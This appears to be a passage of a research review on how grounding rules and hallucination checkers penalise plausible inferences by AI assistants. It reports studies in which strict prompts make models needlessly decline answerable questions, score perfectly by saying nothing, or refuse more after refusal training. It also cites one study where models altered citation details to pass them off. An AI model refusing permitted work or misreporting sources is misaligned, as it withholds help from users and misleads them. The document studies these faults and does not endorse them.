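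VeriGray's definitions allow three labels for this one word, even though the passage and the odds that the word is correct stay the same. If "grow house" means a building for growing cannabis, the connection is linguistic and the summary is Implicitly-Supported. If the term only usually means that, an annotator who found a fuller news report online could cite it and choose Out-Dependent, while one who found no such report would have to choose Fabricated.

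The verdict can also depend on a phrase in the checker's instructions. The prompt for the FaithLens model requires the document to substantiate all the information in a claim. Si and colleagues gave the general-purpose models they compared with FaithLens a different prompt, adapted from a paper by Seo and colleagues. Under that prompt, a claim need not have explicit support but "should be strongly implied" by the document. "Cannabis" very likely passes the second test, but a strict judge could fail it on the first.

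The looser wording helps only with conclusions strong enough to assert. A badly set timer, at 29%, was worth checking, but nobody could say that the cold-store documents strongly imply it. A judge who looks for strong implication has no reason to consider what a test would cost.

FaithLens averaged 86.4 out of 100 on twelve test sets, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1 under the looser prompt. These scores can't show which wording is better, because the models also differ and both are scored against the same human labels. FaithLens gives only a yes-or-no verdict, but it adds a short explanation that would let a developer see that a sentence failed because it went beyond the document rather than contradicting it. Si and colleagues say that finer categories might be useful, but that existing test sets don't all use the same ones.

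### Plausible inferences that testers count as errors

Researchers noticed this problem with an earlier generation of models. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) examined summaries that GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca-13B wrote of everyday conversations. (Lipton here is the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, not the philosopher.) Two professional fact-checkers marked every part of a summary that misrepresented the conversation or lacked evidence in it, and a linguist on the team sorted the errors by type.

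In one conversation, a couple argue over who will fetch Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", though neither speaker says so. Ferracane and colleagues call this a "circumstantial inference" because it rests on circumstantial rather than direct evidence in the conversation. Such inferences made up about 38% of the two newer models' errors, compared with 1% of the errors of BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error of any kind.

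Ferracane and colleagues explain the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that cooperative speakers don't tell each other what both already know. For example, parents don't remind each other whose child Johnny is. A reader who supplies the missing fact is explaining why the speakers left it out, so circumstantial inferences are the closest thing to abduction in any of these tests. They can also go wrong the way abduction does. In another conversation, Peyton asks Cameron for a video game and Cameron answers "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home". The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, but people also call their spouses "honey".

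Ferracane and colleagues say that such inferences may be reasonable in open-ended conversation, but that it is more serious to infer that a patient has diabetes because a doctor and patient discuss blood sugar. Their detector, however, has a language model rate the support for a suspect phrase from 1 to 5 and counts any phrase rated below 5 as unfaithful, even a well-supported guess rated 4.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to build the distinction into the labels of *FaithBench*, for which people annotated 660 summaries by ten language models. Annotators could mark an addition as "benign" if it was clearly a hallucination but was supported by world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning, so that a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome. They could mark it "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about whether it was a hallucination, and "unwanted" if it was clearly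 a hallucination and not benign.

This definition requires only common sense, so a good conjecture might count as benign even though nothing entails it. But annotators found it hard to agree. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were plainly consistent or plainly unwanted, and 0.58 when they also had to label borderline cases. Bao and colleagues concede that agreement on the two borderline labels was low. Ding and colleagues, who took their passages from FaithBench, criticise both labels as subjective. In one case, every annotator accepted a summary that mentioned the 2014 Booker Prize, although the passage said only that it was the prize's 46th year. VeriGray's Out-Dependent class replaces common sense with entailment, which makes the boundary much easier to apply but removes the only category that could have included a merely probable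 inference.

A model's measured hallucination rate and ranking depend considerably on whether benign additions count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced unwanted content in 49% of its summaries, which put it fourth of the ten models. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign additions, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. GPT-4o went from 39% to 66%, and from first place to a tie for second. These rates are high because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the change in ranking is more informative than the rates. It shows that a buyer who picks the model with the lowest "hallucination rate" may be picking the one that adds the least, whether or not the additions are helpful.

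### What checkers do with a harmless addition

FaithBench's labels also show how a checker treats benign additions. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, developed FaithJudge, which gives a language model a summary to judge along with nine other summaries of the same article and their human annotations. The most accurate version flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81%), 34 of 84 benign ones (40%) and 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%). It therefore flagged summaries with harmless additions about three times as often as summaries with no additions.

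Tamber and colleagues then let the judge choose "benign" as a label. It applied the label to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, calling 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. A checker given a middle category may still misapply it, even when it also has annotated examples. Ding and colleagues found similarly that language models recognised few Out-Dependent sentences and mostly classified them as faithful, which makes these checkers laxer in practice than the definitions in their prompts.

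Vectara compared two DeepSeek models using its own detector, HHEM, which flagged hallucinations in 14.3% of R1's summaries but only 3.9% of those by V3, an earlier model. To find out why, the company randomly selected 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one model's summary and asked five people to review both summaries.

| | Hallucinated, of 50 | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
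| DeepSeek V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

In this sample, the two models made nearly the same number of bad additions and differed almost entirely in the number of benign ones. Vectara suggests that R1 was "overhelping". It also admits that its sampling method may have inflated the benign share (33 of 46), so the table doesn't show what proportion of R1's additions were harmless in general use.

HHEM agreed with the reviewers on 88% of the R1 summaries. A language model that was simply asked whether a summary contained hallucinations agreed on 14%, so it caught at most seven of the 46. Vectara presents this as a reason to use its product. Someone who wants to keep inferences like "cannabis" could draw the opposite conclusion, since most of what the language model let through was benign. Vectara's detector also helped choose the sample, so the sample is not a neutral basis for comparing the two.

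Most of the benign additions that Vectara prints are background knowledge rather than hypotheses like a diagnosis. R1 added that a television show was South Korean, that the film *Rio* was animated, and that a disease with 150,000 reported cases by 14 March was COVID-19. The first two are facts that the model had learned and the passage had left out. The third takes a small inference that almost anyone who lived through 2020 would make without noticing. The figures show that checkers penalise true background knowledge. They don't directly measure how often checkers reject a good hypothesis about something still unsettled, and none of these studies collected a set of such hypotheses.

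### Changing the criterion

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a checker's definition matters as well as its skill. Three small language models each answered 300 general-knowledge questions that had short reference answers. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking things up when the reference answer didn't settle the matter, and found hallucinations in 401. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271.

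Valjakka and colleagues then gave the same answers to automatic judges under two definitions of hallucination. The first counted any claim that the reference answer did not support, and barred the judge from using outside knowledge. The second counted only claims that contradicted the reference or themselves, or that got a specific detail wrong, and it explicitly did not treat absence from the reference as contradiction. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris", the second definition accepts "Paris, the capital of France" and rejects "Paris, founded in 1887", while the first, read literally, rejects both.

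The table adds up the results for the three answering models. A false alarm is a correct answer that the checker flagged, and a miss is a hallucination that it passed. The first two rows are for a model trained to recognise entailment.

| Checker | Definition | False alarms, of 499 | Misses, of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, threshold 0.5 | unsupported | 468 | 6 |
| Entailment model, threshold 0.01 | unsupported | 187 | 120 |
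| GPT-5.4 | unsupported | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | false | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | unsupported | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | false | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | unsupported | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B | false | 26 | 260 |

At the usual threshold, the entailment model flagged 94% of the correct answers. Even at 0.01, the best threshold Valjakka and colleagues could find using the human labels, the model made 307 errors. These results are what one would expect if the model's scores measure only entailment.

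GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from 381 to 76 under the looser second definition, while its misses rose from 4 to 47. Total errors dropped by about two thirds. The second definition came with a longer and more structured prompt, so Valjakka and colleagues also tested a structured version of the first definition and a terse version of the second on the smaller GPT-5-mini. Only the change of definition made a difference. When they cut the extra material out of some answers and judged them again under the first definition, the share of correct answers that raised a false alarm fell from 53% to 23%.

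Claude Opus 4.7 raised only 84 false alarms under the first definition, apparently because it interpreted "not supported" much more leniently than GPT-5.4 did. A developer who uses the same grounding prompt with a different judge may therefore get a different rule. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations under the looser definition. With a weak judge, a strict definition may be safer, even for someone who dislikes it in principle.

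These figures don't carry over directly to an assistant that works from documents. A reference answer is often only a word or two long, so almost anything a model adds will be missing from it, whereas five cold-store documents support much more. Valjakka and colleagues also say that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents. They object to tests that are meant to measure truth but measure support instead.

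A checker for factual correctness may not treat a conjecture any better. The formal definition counts a specific claim as a hallucination unless annotators judge it to be true, but the written instructions count it as one only if they judge it to be false. For trivia questions, the two rules give much the same results because somebody can look up the answer. But nobody can look up whether the new timer is running too long a defrost. The definition would flag that claim until the manager checked, while the instructions would let it through, along with any other guess about the freezer that nobody had disproved.

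## Do assistants reason worse when told not to go beyond their sources?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that telling models not to go beyond their sources can make them withhold correct answers, including some that the documents state outright. But no published experiment appears to have measured the effect on abductive inference. Such an instruction could do more damage than a checker that rejects conjectures after the assistant has written them, because it takes effect earlier. The assistant might think of a good explanation and withhold it, or it might never think of one.

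### Facts planted in Balzac

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) adapted the best-known kind of long-document test. They condensed Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels about two million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), to fit each model. They then added invented facts about the characters, which no model could have known from its training, and asked each model 30 questions. Extraction questions asked for a planted fact, and inference questions asked for a conclusion that followed from the facts. Faithfulness questions asked about something missing from the text, and the correct response was to say it was missing.

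Each quiz ran under two prompts. The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer "without adding new assumptions" if the story did not state one. The strict prompt repeated this and told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the story did not even imply an answer. It also prohibited any "inference beyond the text" and added "Don't make it up."

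Every model answered 100 quizzes under each prompt, covering ten text lengths and ten positions for the planted facts. The table gives the percentage correct under the standard prompt, then under the strict one.

| Model | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
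| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, longest text only | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of accuracy a "Safety Tax", but only GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell much. DeepSeek's faithfulness score rose by 4.5 points while its inference score barely moved, so the loss isn't inevitable.

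Whether GPT-5-mini's drop in fabrications was worth the lost correct answers depends on the length of the text. If each quiz had ten questions of each type, which is consistent with the scores, the strict prompt led to 140 fewer fabrications and 61 fewer correct answers in the 90 quizzes on shorter texts. In the ten quizzes on the longest text, it led to 17 fewer fabrications and 37 fewer correct answers. These totals also depend on how often people ask about things that aren't in the text, which was a third of the time in this quiz.

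### The prompt cost facts as well as inferences

Under the strict prompt, GPT-5-mini's score for extracting planted facts fell by 6.1 points overall, and its inference score fell by 3.7. On the longest text, the scores fell by 17 and 20 points respectively, which is too close to tell apart with about 100 questions of each type. If the prompt had specifically inhibited reasoning, only the inference score should have fallen. A simpler explanation is that the model often had low confidence that it had found the relevant passage, and the strict prompt gave it a response to use in those cases.

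The comparison also lacks a prompt with no grounding rule. Both prompts forbid new assumptions, so both are close to an entailment rule. The strict one adds sterner wording and a standard way to decline, and we can't tell from the results which addition mattered.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili excluded abduction by defining logical inference as "non-abductive reasoning" to conclusions that the evidence entails or directly supports, as opposed to plausible explanations. If they had asked why the freezer room warmed up, the answer "the new timer is probably running too long a defrost" would have broken the rules in both prompts. Their study therefore measures how much a strict prompt reduces reasoning that the prompt allows. A model that withholds facts it could have found on the page would probably withhold hypotheses too, but these scores don't show how many.

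All four were inexpensive models from 2025, chosen because businesses run such models in bulk. Much stronger models are now available. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili didn't test a softer prompt that asked for accuracy without demanding refusal, but they expect it would recover some of the lost answers and let through more fabrications.

### A perfect score for saying nothing

A program that printed "Not mentioned" 30 times would score 0% for extraction, 0% for inference and 100% for faithfulness. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "Faithfulness Masking", and GPT-5-mini produced real examples of it. In a second experiment, they planted ten sentences in the longest text, using nine different patterns of placement. When the placement followed a bell curve, with most of the sentences near the middle, the model scored 60% for both extraction and inference under the standard prompt. Under the strict prompt,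 it scored 0% for both and 100% for faithfulness.

That result comes from one quiz per prompt, so it may be partly luck. When the cluster in the middle was even tighter, GPT-5-mini scored 0%, 0% and 100% under the standard prompt as well, which the strict wording can't have caused.

A measure of support can go wrong in the same way. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, studied how a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, responds when someone tampers with the passages it retrieves. An earlier version of the study reported that unsupported answers fell from 28.9% to 12.2% as the tampering increased. But the measure counted every refusal as supported, and the model was refusing more often. Among the answers it did give, the unsupported share fell unevenly and only from 33.1% to 25.4%, and Fasolino withdrew the claim.

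*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on every question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that lacks the key information. A model passes only if it answers correctly with the first passage and abstains with the second, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

They told 39 open models to answer solely from the passage or say "I don't know". For 35 of the 39, answering without support was the commoner fault. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, answered 33% of the questions it should have declined and declined 8% of those it should have answered. Olmo 3 7B did the reverse, with 12% and 48%. For most of these models, then, a context-only rule was too weak to do its job. (The count of unsupported answers includes correct ones, so some of what the rule failed to stop may have been worth having.)

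The same results hint that the rule interferes more with reasoning than with looking up a single fact. About 30 of the 39 models wrongly abstained more often when they had to combine several facts than when one fact was enough. Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, did so on 32% of the combined questions and 15% of the single ones. Among the stronger models the gap was usually only a few points. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the models without the rule, so the gap may simply reflect that the combined questions were harder.

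### With and without a context-only instruction

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, though for facts rather than explanations. It gave six open models multiple-choice questions, such as what the minimum wage was in a certain state on a certain date, and always included "Insufficient information" as an option. The models first answered with no instruction about how to use the context. They then answered after being told to rely only on context that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable context was missing or contradictory.

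Even when the context stated the right answer, the instruction reduced correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3%. The rule allowed that answer and no inference was needed to find it, so some of the lost accuracy, as in the Balzac quizzes, came from errors in plain reading.

The harm was much greater when the context gave a true fact about the wrong year, place or person. Wang and colleagues looked only at questions that each model could answer from memory.

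| Response | No instruction | Context-only instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| The wrong answer suggested by the context | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| "Insufficient information" | 12.2% | 77.9% |

The instruction prevented about three and a half correct answers for each misled one it prevented. The models were mostly following the instruction, which required them to abstain here. Each had to choose a letter without reasoning first, so the result may differ for larger models that reason before answering.

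Fasolino's small model also followed the instruction to answer only from the context. When given three true but irrelevant passages under this rule, it declined to answer all 147 times. When it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% right. With relevant passages and the context-only rule, it got 77.6% right, because retrieval sometimes missed the necessary fact. It could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory, but under the rule it replied "Not enough information". The test had only 37 different questions, all about well-known subjects.

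These are losses of remembered facts, but they affect abduction indirectly, because thinking of a hypothesis requires knowing what could have produced the evidence. The cold-store manager's documents include a manual page that supplies this knowledge for the timer, but they contain nothing about compressors. An assistant limited to them couldn't have suggested the most likely cause according to the engineer's revised figures. A context-only rule can therefore shorten the list of rival hypotheses as well as restrict what the assistant may say about them.

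### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train this caution into the model. Zhang and colleagues did so with a reward that could discourage conjecture. When a passage lacked the key information, the model gained a point for abstaining and lost a point for any answer, even a well-reasoned guess that was right. When the passage was sufficient, the model gained a point for a correct answer, gained nothing for a wrong one, and lost a point for abstaining.

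The choice of examples mattered. In one run, all the answerable examples needed a single fact and all the unanswerable ones needed several. Llama 3.1 8B then abstained on 95.6% of answerable questions that needed several facts, apparently because it had learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the evidence. Similarly, if the unanswerable examples in a training set are mostly "why" questions, the model may learn to decline "why" questions.

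Training on matched pairs worked much better. On questions that needed several facts, the same model's correct answers rose from 73.8% to 76.4%, and its correct abstentions from 43.4% to 81.9%. Its scores on unrelated tests of mathematics and general knowledge mostly held steady or improved slightly.

Other experiments also suggest that making a model more cautious doesn't always make it less able. *GRACE* (2026) reports that rewarding reasoning steps that the context supports also improved task accuracy. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a method that made reasoning models abstain more appropriately without harming their reasoning. It is applied while the model is answering and requires no retraining. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), ten training updates on a single problem raised the accuracy of two small Qwen models by nearly 20 percentage points across seven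 tests.

Models sometimes answer when they should abstain, and sometimes refuse needlessly. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), a refusal-training method called R-tuning raised one model's needless refusals from zero to 10.5%. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on flawed passages and found both overconfidence and overcaution. On tasks with several documents, even leading models chose correctly between answering and refusing in less than half of cases.

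The prompt can still matter after such training. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left it out of the test prompts, the model got every unanswerable question wrong.

The effect of reducing hallucination on original ideas seems to depend on the method. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on programming problems and two of them on story writing. Having the model question and revise its own draft generally produced more varied work. Changing how the model chooses each word produced slightly less varied work, and retrieving documents made little difference. Inventing a plot differs from explaining a temperature log, but the results count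 against assuming that every safeguard against hallucination suppresses hypotheses.

### The missing experiment

Existing tests of abduction lack a grounding rule. The earlier survey by Salimi and colleagues found no widely adopted framework for measuring abduction in language models. Some of the same researchers have since run eight language models on 27 datasets in *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026). On most datasets, they used two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and the other for reasoning first, and neither included a grounding rule.

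*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It gave models 1,035 clinical cases to diagnose, with one prompt that asked only for a diagnosis and others that allowed abstention. But a model that is allowed to abstain may still name a disease that the findings don't entail, so these prompts don't impose a grounding rule. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) tested a system that speculates, then criticises and filters its own ideas. It found that simply prompting a model for hypotheses was usually among the weakest methods. This study tested how to organise speculation, so it doesn't show what happens when a prompt forbids it.

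A direct test would use closed investigations that eventually established a cause, such as investigations of equipment failures. The model would see only the documents from before the cause was established, and specialists would confirm that at least two explanations fit them. The files would have to be unpublished, for the same reason that the Balzac facts had to be invented. The model would analyze each case under four prompts that differ only in the grounding rule.

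| Rule | Instruction | What an obedient assistant could say about the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explain what probably happened. | The new timer is probably running too long a defrost. |
| Vague | The same, plus "Use only the documents provided." | It depends on how the assistant reads the instruction. |
| Entailment | State only what the documents state or entail. | The documents do not settle the cause. |
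| Step shown | Offer a hypothesis if you label it, cite the evidence and show the step between them. | The timer is worth checking, because the warming began about ten hours after its replacement and a long defrost would produce it. |

An assistant that obeys the entailment rule can't name a cause, so that prompt mainly tests obedience. The vague rule is more interesting because developers actually write rules like it, and nobody knows how strictly models interpret them. All four prompts should say that "the documents do not settle this" is an acceptable answer. If only some do, a drop in hypotheses might come from offering that answer, as may have happened with GPT-5-mini. Omitting it from all four would also be risky. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked models for journal articles only and gave them no way to decline, and some altered the details of conference papers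 to make them look like journal articles.

A test of whether a model finds correct hypotheses should have it write its own explanations instead of choosing from a list. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, average accuracy was 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without, so the options themselves raise scores. Graders would record whether the true cause came first and whether it appeared at all. They would also need to penalise padding, since a model could name 30 causes and be right by accident. *GEAR* (2025) offers a partial solution for puzzles that a computer can check. It counts only hypotheses that fit every observation and differ from the earlier ones, and stops after three bad ones.

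No document in the test should name the cause, or the test will measure reading rather than inference. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from hospital records, models without special training for the task recovered 37–65% of the diagnoses that the record named, but at most 31% of those it didn't. If models do that badly on cases like the cold-store one without a strict rule, there will be little inference for the rule to suppress.

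To measure invented evidence, graders would check every observation that the answer attributes to the documents against the documents themselves. Hypotheses presented as hypotheses wouldn't count as invented evidence. People would have to do the grading or review it closely, because many automatic checkers give conjectures and invented observations the same label.

**Calibration.** After each answer, a second message would lift the rule and ask for the probability of each explanation, including "something else". These probabilities can be graded with the Brier score, a standard measure that averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the explanation was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. The engineer who gave the timer 67% would score 0.11 if the timer was the cause and 0.45 if it wasn't. Her revised figure of 29% would score 0.50 if the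 timer was the cause and 0.08 if it wasn't.

The second message would also help to distinguish poor reasoning from a failure to report an idea. If a model leaves the timer out of its answer under the strict rule but includes it as soon as the rule is lifted, the rule probably stopped it from reporting the idea. If, after the rule is lifted, it does worse than a model that never had the rule, the rule probably impaired its reasoning as well. This isn't conclusive, because the second message gives the model another chance to think.

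Each case also needs two control versions. One would add a document that settles the cause, which the model could report under any of the four rules. The other would remove the main clue, such as the work order for the timer, to catch models that favour the same explanation regardless of the evidence. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) used similar controls, pairing impossible programming requests with solvable near-copies. Models invented something in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests, but wrongly refused the solvable ones only once in 1,547 times. Without the solvable requests, the study could not have shown whether models that refused were telling impossible requests from solvable ones.

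The experiment needn't be large. Suppose that under the vague rule a model loses the correct hypothesis in 15% of cases and finds it in another 5% that it had previously missed. About 155 cases would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Testing three versions of each case under four prompts would require 1,860 first answers from each model. Fasolino generated 1,911 in about 38 hours on a computer with 8 GB of memory, though from much shorter documents. The hard part would be finding 155 unpublished files in which somebody had established the cause.

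## How good are the explanations that assistants propose?

A strict grounding rule does little harm if the conjectures it removes are bad. Test results range from excellent to poor, depending partly on whether the model has to think of the explanation itself. Most of the tests use short stories, murder mysteries, logic puzzles or patients' symptoms, so they are only a rough guide to how well an assistant would interpret a freezer log.

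### Picking an explanation from a list

For their survey of abductive reasoning, Salimi and colleagues tested eleven language models and scored them separately on generating explanations and selecting them. In the selection tests, the model picks from or ranks a given set of candidate explanations. The table shows the percentage correct for two OpenAI models, the older GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4, and the human average.

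| Test | Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Pick the likelier of two accounts of what happened between two events | 87.2 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| e-CARE | Pick the likelier cause of an everyday event | 87.4 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| DDXPlus | Rank a patient's possible diagnoses (right one first) | 75.2 | 79.8 | n/a |
| DDXPlus | The same (right one in the top three) | 96.7 | 98.7 | n/a |
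| True Detective | Solve a long detective story | 39.7 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| MuSR | Solve a murder mystery | 68.0 | 60.8 | 92.1 |

GPT-5.4 scores about four points below people on the two short everyday tests. The gap used to be much wider. Sood, Grace and colleagues (2025) note in *Abductive Computational Systems* that a model trained for ART in 2020 scored only 68.9%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 86.2% in their own test, but they warn that the test questions may have been in its training data.

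Longer stories are harder, probably because the clues are scattered. GPT-5.4 comes close to the average person on True Detective, where the best human solvers exceed 80%. On the MuSR mysteries it is far behind people and also did worse than GPT-4o, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single score. Salimi and colleagues used one direct prompt for each test, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so current models can probably do better.

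A model can choose the wrong answer even when it can correctly recall the decisive fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. They put 2,925 such questions to models from four developers. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and the models made many of these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

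Hu and colleagues found the same fault in everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this kind, the Gemini model made errors on 3.6%, the GPT model on 8.8%, the Claude model on 16.2% and the DeepSeek model on 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may follow an association common in its training text, such as short distances with walking, and give too little weight to the detail that matters. In Bayesian terms, it relies on the priors and neglects the likelihoods. The refrigeration engineer would have made the same mistake if she had still thought a faulty probe was the most likely cause after seeing the log. Hu and colleagues infer this mechanism from the models' answers and did not observe it inside the models.

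Older models also had trouble rejecting bad explanations. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 216 small logic puzzles. For half of them, the correct answer was "Neither is a good explanation". To use Peirce's example, such a puzzle might say that every bean in the bag is white and that these beans came from the bag. "These beans are white" follows from that, but doesn't explain how they came from the bag. GPT-4 got none of these 108 puzzles right without worked examples, and Llama-3-70B got 63% right with eight worked examples. Abe and colleagues allowed the models only a few words of output, so they couldn't reason step by step before answering.

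### Thinking of the explanation

In the generation tests, the model writes its own explanation. Salimi and colleagues report no separate human score for these tests, but in two of them a judge compared the model's explanation with a human-written one. In those two, a score above 50% means the judge usually preferred the model's explanation.

| Test | What the model writes | Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
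|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | What happened between two events | Preferred to a human explanation | 67.6 | 71.3 |
| UNcommonsense | Why something unusual happened | Preferred to a human explanation | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| DDXPlus | A list of diagnoses | Right disease in the top three | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| AbductionRules | The missing premise in a logic puzzle | Correct | 95.2 | 99.6 |
| ProofWriter | The missing fact in a logic puzzle | Correct | 14.0 | 21.5 |

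GPT-5.4 writes everyday explanations that compare well with people's. On UNcommonsense, its win rate was 84.0% against the original human explanations and 61.5% against a set of improved human explanations. These win rates measure which explanation the judge thinks reads better, not which is correct, because the stories are invented and have no true cause.

DDXPlus is more informative because its cases have a right answer and models were tested both with and without a list of candidate diagnoses. GPT-5.4 put the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7% of the time when it received the list, but 63.0% of the time when it had to propose the candidates itself. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since a list that contains the answer makes the task much easier, and the judge was strict about matching disease names. Still, all eleven models dropped by more than 35 points.

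This result illustrates the bad-lot problem, because a model that ranks explanations well still can't choose one it never generated, just as the engineer couldn't before her colleague mentioned the compressor. With 100 such patients, an entailment rule would remove about 63 lists that contained the right disease and 37 that didn't. How much is lost depends on how hard it is to check three candidates, which is easy for a defrost timer but may be difficult for a disease.

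The low ProofWriter scores, by contrast, are at least partly due to how answers are marked. Several different facts might complete the same proof, but the answer key may accept only one, so a sensible alternative counts as an error. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-5.4 scored 61.6 out of 100 instead of 21.5.

Salimi and colleagues also collected results from three earlier studies that tested models on several kinds of reasoning. The median accuracy was 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The tasks weren't matched for difficulty, and few of the comparisons used the same model under the same conditions. But if the pattern holds, an entailment rule confines a model to the kind of inference it does best, which counts in the rule's favour.

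### Deciding what to test

An assistant that often misses the true explanation can still be useful if it is good at choosing what to check next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to this in machine-learning research. The model under test proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model read the results and decided what to try next. It worked on eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each task was limited to 40 hours on a powerful graphics chip.

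Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model had a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

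A researcher who reaches the same score on this test with less than half the computing has put the trials in a good order, a skill Peirce would have recognised. Each proposed experiment also rests on a guess about what is holding the score back, but that guess needn't be an explanation. A researcher can do well by finding that a change works, without knowing why.

After each attempt, TasteVal also gives the model its score on examples similar to those in the final test. Most people with a puzzle lack such quick feedback. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this score and the method for calculating it, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison still saw their scores. The results are better evidence that a model can choose what to check first, such as the timer, than that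 it can identify what caused the warming.

The models were weak at measuring random variation, which matters for explanation. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the results varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. People who skip this step may end up explaining random variation. For example, if the cold store's probe jumps by a few degrees every week for no reason, a small rise on Sunday doesn't need a cause.

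Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted. None of these contained a component that was absent from the published literature, and none of the experts' solutions did either. Most of the better solutions combined known methods in new ways. That is enough for ordinary troubleshooting, because causes such as an overlong defrost are already known.

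Models do worse when they have to judge ideas without trying them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the task was to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% agreement between humans. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), eleven leading models sorted management research pitches into four levels of quality. They averaged 31% accuracy, barely above chance. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did much better.

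In two tests from November 2026, the ideas that models wrote were similarly uneven. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared over 90,000 model-written proposals with the research that people published the following year. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist's published work. The latest models did better on study design but seldom chose better questions.

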